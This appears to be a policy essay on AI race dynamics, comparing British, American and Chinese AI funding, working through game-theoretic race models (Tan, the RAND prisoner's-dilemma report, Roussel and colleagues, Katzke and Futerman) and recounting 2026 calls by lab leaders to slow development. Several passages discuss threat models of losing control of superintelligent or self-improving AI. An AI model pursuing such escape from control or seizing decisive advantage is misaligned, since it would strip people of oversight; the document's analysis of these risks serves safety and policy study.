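British funding for AI has changed more because of the public finances than because of forecasts about AI. In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its Conservative predecessor had promised them without providing the money. Ten months later it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. Many AI researchers shortened their timelines in between, but the Treasury was also settling the new government's first full spending plans, and ministers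 presented the computer as a tool for science and economic growth. The largest sums came from American technology companies, which in September 2025 pledged to invest £31 billion in Britain.

Governments worried about powerful AI have responded mostly with diplomacy and testing. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models and invited governments, including China's, to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The taskforce has since become the AI Security Institute, which tests new models before and after their release. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, and proposed an international agreement to keep it under control.

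Britain's choice is what the race models suggest a follower that cannot catch up would do. Such a country gains little from running faster but will share in any disaster, so it benefits more from rules that bind the leaders than from another supercomputer. Another, simpler explanation is that hosting summits is cheap and gives a country influence over a technology that others own.

### How closely the money follows the belief

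The table lists the main public sums alongside some private ones. They cover different things and different years, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Country | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Roughly $3 billion requested for civilian AI research in fiscal 2025; more than $320 million announced for the Genesis Mission in December 2025 | $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 |
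| China | About 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of capital spending forecast for 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) from Alibaba over three years from 2025 |
| Britain | £2 billion over about four years, set in 2025 | £31 billion pledged by American companies in September 2025 |

Comparing these sums with a government's "belief" assumes that the government has a single belief. In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that within days Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. By 20 November he was promising "joint guardrails" with China. Congress, which controls the money, includes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and many members who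 have never given a date for AGI. Budgets result from bargaining among these politicians, so they may not match anyone's forecast.

In the United States, public funding for AI hardly follows officials' beliefs about timing. Officials who thought AGI was close kept research budgets within the same narrow range as officials who thought it was a distraction. Export policy matched their beliefs more closely, and was stricter under the administration whose advisers expected AGI soon. But two administrations are too few to prove the connection, and they also differed over trade and how much to trust business.

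China's AI funding fits its government's stated beliefs about timing better than Britain's does. China's leaders describe AI as a tool for modernising the economy over ten years, and they spend on chips, electricity and adoption over about that period. This would be stronger evidence that beliefs about timing affect the willingness to race if China had enough chips to choose a faster approach. British ministers have sounded the most worried about future AI, but their funding has mostly depended on the state of the public finances.

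A change in China would be the easiest to recognise. ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government to start pooling computing power in one place while its leaders change how they talk about AGI. One could add a decision to allow in every available foreign chip, even if this hurt Chinese chipmakers.

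## Can believing that decisive AI is near make actors slow down?

A government that expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage within a few years has a reason to hurry, but it also has a reason to stop if it doubts that anyone could control such a system. Race models differ on which reason should outweigh the other. In one model, fear of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision, however bad the catastrophe would be, while in another, enough fear makes mutual restraint stable. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what each side expects its rival to do.

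### When the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan, a finance scholar, derives the bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose D. The country that comes second gets a share S of any prize. Their expected payoffs are

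First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Going first beats coming second whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2S)π)

But going first has a positive expected value only when V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose I is 1, π is 80 percent, D is 20 and the winner takes everything. The limits are then 1.25 and 6.25. With a prize of 3, a country expects −2.6 from going first and −4 from coming second, so it goes first. Doubling D to 40 raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged. Discount rates make no difference, because the country compares two payoffs that arrive at the same time.

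In this model, the chance of a safe system rises with the years spent on safety research, and after τ years it is 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.2, eight years of research give an 80 percent chance and two years give 33 percent. After only two years, a country should still go first for any prize above about 3, although deployment has a positive value only for prizes above about 44. A nearer deployment date therefore makes countries only slightly more careful, even though the race becomes much more dangerous.

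Fear can even make actors speed up. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent. With D at 20, stopping the rival from going first reduces the country's expected loss by 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. By the same formula, a country that trusted its rival's precautions more than its own would have a reason to let the rival go first.

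One remedy is to require collateral that a country forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the country that goes first can lose this money, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, a liability of 40, or twice D, would raise the lower limit to 11.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two countries together. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But in his formula the deployer loses the money only if the system proves unsafe, whereas under the rule he describes, an uncertified deployer loses it either way. Under that rule, a forfeit of 8 would have the same effect as a forfeit of 40 that applies only if the system proves unsafe.

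The other remedy is to share the prize. The loser would need 44 percent of it to raise the limit to 11.25, and 25 percent would raise it only to 2.5. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could also refuse to share, so the loser would have to rely on an agreement it could no longer enforce.

### When fear makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

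The table shows one country's expected payoffs when A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent.

| Loss if anyone accelerates (c) | This country's choice | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal pace | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Normal pace | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries accelerate and get 5, although they could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country whose rival keeps the normal pace does best by keeping it too, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. The change comes at

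c = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

which is 2 here. The right-hand side is the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating while its rival doesn't.

Above that point, mutual acceleration is also stable, so each country still has to guess what the other will do. In this example, restraint is the better choice if the rival's chance of holding back is above 2/c. That threshold is 67 percent when c is 3, but only 20 percent when c is 10. Countries need less trust in each other as the danger grows, but they always need some.

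### What divides the two models

In the last column of the table, accelerating is better by 2 whether c is 1 or 3. If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer the loss whatever the other country does, so the loss doesn't affect that country's choice, just as in Tan's model. Tan's result is therefore a special case of the RAND game, in which a country is certain that its rival will accelerate.

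Tan explains the difference in a similar way. He thinks Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. His comparison with nuclear weapons supports this. If a country can survive by not attacking, waiting is worth zero instead of −(1 − π)D, so the expected damage no longer cancels out and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. A similar argument weakens his claim that a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster short of catastrophe, would not slow the race. Such a disaster might change what each country expects the other to do, even if it left the prize unchanged.

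Both models also assume that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each country that accelerates adds a loss of 3, for a total of 6 if both do. Accelerating against an accelerating rival then yields 0 and keeping the normal pace yields 1, so restraint is better whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility as an extension. The assumption of added danger seems realistic if either country could lose control of its own system, and less realistic if the first system to arrive will determine the outcome.

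### What a nearer date does

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace and keep it until AGI arrives, earning income from ordinary AI each round. Treating each round as a year lets us see the effect of AGI arriving sooner.

Suppose c is 3 and a country can earn an extra 0.5 a year from ordinary AI by accelerating alone. The income is a reason to accelerate, and the danger when AGI arrives is a reason not to. Restraint is stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is above one third, because otherwise the years of extra income outweigh the danger. Now suppose c is 1 and accelerating costs 0.5 a year. The reason to accelerate is now the prize, and restraint is stable only if the yearly chance of AGI is below one third.

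Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round among the conditions that help cooperation. By their own formula, this is true for a country that is confident about how the race will end, but false for one that is frightened. A nearer date gives more weight to what a country believes about the ending, so it should make the frightened country more cautious and the confident one more reckless. The model treats the chance of AGI in each round as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that accelerating brings AGI sooner.

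Punishment also deters less when actors believe decisive AI is near. Countries might agree to go slowly and threaten to accelerate permanently if either cheats. That threat is a strong deterrent when many profitable years lie ahead, but a weak one in what both sides expect to be the last year. Monitoring may also fail near the end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a leader while its rival is far behind, but to provoke a sprint near the end, when the follower can see that it is about to lose.

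### Pausing while a rival races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which a country should pause even if its rival doesn't. The paper's game is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant fields. In the game, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins and none if a pausing country wins. C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe victory, so a C of 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.

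For two equally capable countries and a winner-takes-all prize, their formulas give these results when the winner is fairly predictable:

- Below a C of about 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.
- Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does.

Pausing alone can make sense here because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A country that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. Its pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

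Restraint becomes easier if winning matters less. When the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of victory, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who will win also makes restraint easier, and doubling the model's measure of that uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. But someone who expects superintelligence very soon may feel surer about how to build it and who will build it first, which would favour racing.

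When one country is ahead, it can have reason to slow down while the country further from superintelligence keeps racing. If the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning at equal speeds, it should pause on its own once C exceeds about 1.4. The follower should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

The "pause" in this game is milder than the moratorium Roussel and colleagues discuss. Countries that pause keep competing, and one eventually wins with a perfectly safe system. If pausing left a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and slowed countries just as much, equally matched countries would need a C of 2.7, rather than 1.6, to keep a mutual pause.

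Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Letters and polls are also weak evidence of what a government would give up, and the new institutes test AI models without limiting how fast companies build them.

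### A decisive prize invites attack

In the games so far, the danger comes from the technology itself going wrong. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that rivals would be dangerous too. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask how a nuclear-armed rival would react. The rival would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, and with it its independence, so it might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

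They think a country could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the main reason for hurrying would disappear. The country might keep the project secret, which would be difficult given the buildings, electricity and staff involved. Or its rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Espionage makes this worse, because rivals keep up if they can steal the research and have more reason to attack if they can't.

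Katzke and Futerman also think that a decisive advantage is likely to come with a loss of control over the AI. Slow progress would give rivals time to copy the leader or interfere, so only a very rapid leap is likely to put one country decisively ahead, and such a leap would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. If researchers did control it, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy they were trying to protect.

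Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 means being able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They also argue that racing harms safety research directly. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

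They then turn these arguments into payoffs. In their starting table, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Doubts about whether any country would gain a decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

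That is true only in a strict sense. With these payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back would lead a country to race. The argument works only if something makes the rival less likely to race, or makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

One possible way to make actors slow down is for countries to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry about escalation. They also expect better chips and algorithms eventually to make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary.

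### The case for racing anyway

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and reply that a rival determined to build the system will bring them about anyway. In that case, they can argue, racing adds a little to the danger but greatly reduces the chance of living under the rival's control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no country is certain its rival will race whatever happens, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if it did have that certainty.

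An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how strong the reply can be. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would end in loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20.

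If the American project also carries a 15 percent risk of an equally bad war, the combined risk of going ahead rises to 23.5 percent and stopping becomes the better choice. But if the United States thinks China is very close and raises its estimate of the risk of stopping from 20 to 50 percent, going ahead becomes the better choice again. News that decisive AI is near can therefore make both going ahead and stopping look more dangerous.

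Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with their work, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. This is a reason to build each generation of models, but a weaker reason to replace it quickly, because racing leaves researchers less time to work with each new model.

### The calls to slow down

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

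In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, and that Altman and Musk quickly agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. His first reason was how fast AI had been advancing since about that summer. This is unusually direct evidence that seeing powerful AI approach can make someone want to slow down, even someone who had expected it early and had spent heavily to build it.

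ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan for leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on progress with the help of democratic governments. He also suggested agreements with countries such as China, beginning with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He did not propose that Anthropic stop while others continued, and his position resembles that of a country in the RAND game that fears acceleration and will hold back if others do.

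President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to rivalry with China and adds that Trump and his allies considered the warnings exaggerated or self-serving. Someone who expects China to continue regardless could refuse for Tan's reason, but Trump also seems to have thought the danger was smaller than the warnings implied, so his refusal can't show which belief mattered more. Congress was divided and had passed no major AI safety law.

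### What the companies did

ABC News points out that any leading company could in theory slow down at any time. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would too. Such access could help each company trust the other's safety claims, but it doesn't slow either down. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing to 2027 or later while it continued its safety work. The delay eases pressure from investors but doesn't limit the company's research.

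Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it fell short in safety tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up an early release, but this is only weak evidence about whether it slowed its research.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it. The essay set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Parekh (2026) describes two of these steps in *AI*. Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

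Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would be a fairer comparison. If reaching the dangerous stage takes six more generations of models, as he supposes, 14-day waits would add 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

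The delay in pre-training is a real change in conduct, since Anthropic accepted it before any law or agreement required it. But the delay is small enough that Anthropic may still want to win. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much. Anthropic's published commitments to buy computing had grown during the autumn, after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Much of that computing will serve customers, but a company preparing for a long slowdown in research would probably keep more freedom to cancel its purchases.

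### Holding back a model without slowing down

Axios reported in November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

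Keeping a model private could protect the public from misuse, but it would not necessarily slow the race. A company can use the model to write code and design its successor, so research could speed up while outsiders saw fewer releases. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Amodei's 14-day wait is therefore better targeted than a delay in release, although it is very short. Shifting computing from building stronger models to safety research would be clearer evidence of restraint than either.

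Britain has made the most direct proposal of any government. In November, Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI. He plans to seek this "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The compact Burnham outlined does not limit how fast AI is developed. Its disclosures and checks could still help, because governments that fear AI need some way to tell whether their rivals are holding back. But if self-improving AI is as near as Burnham fears, it may arrive before governments agree on how to check on each other.
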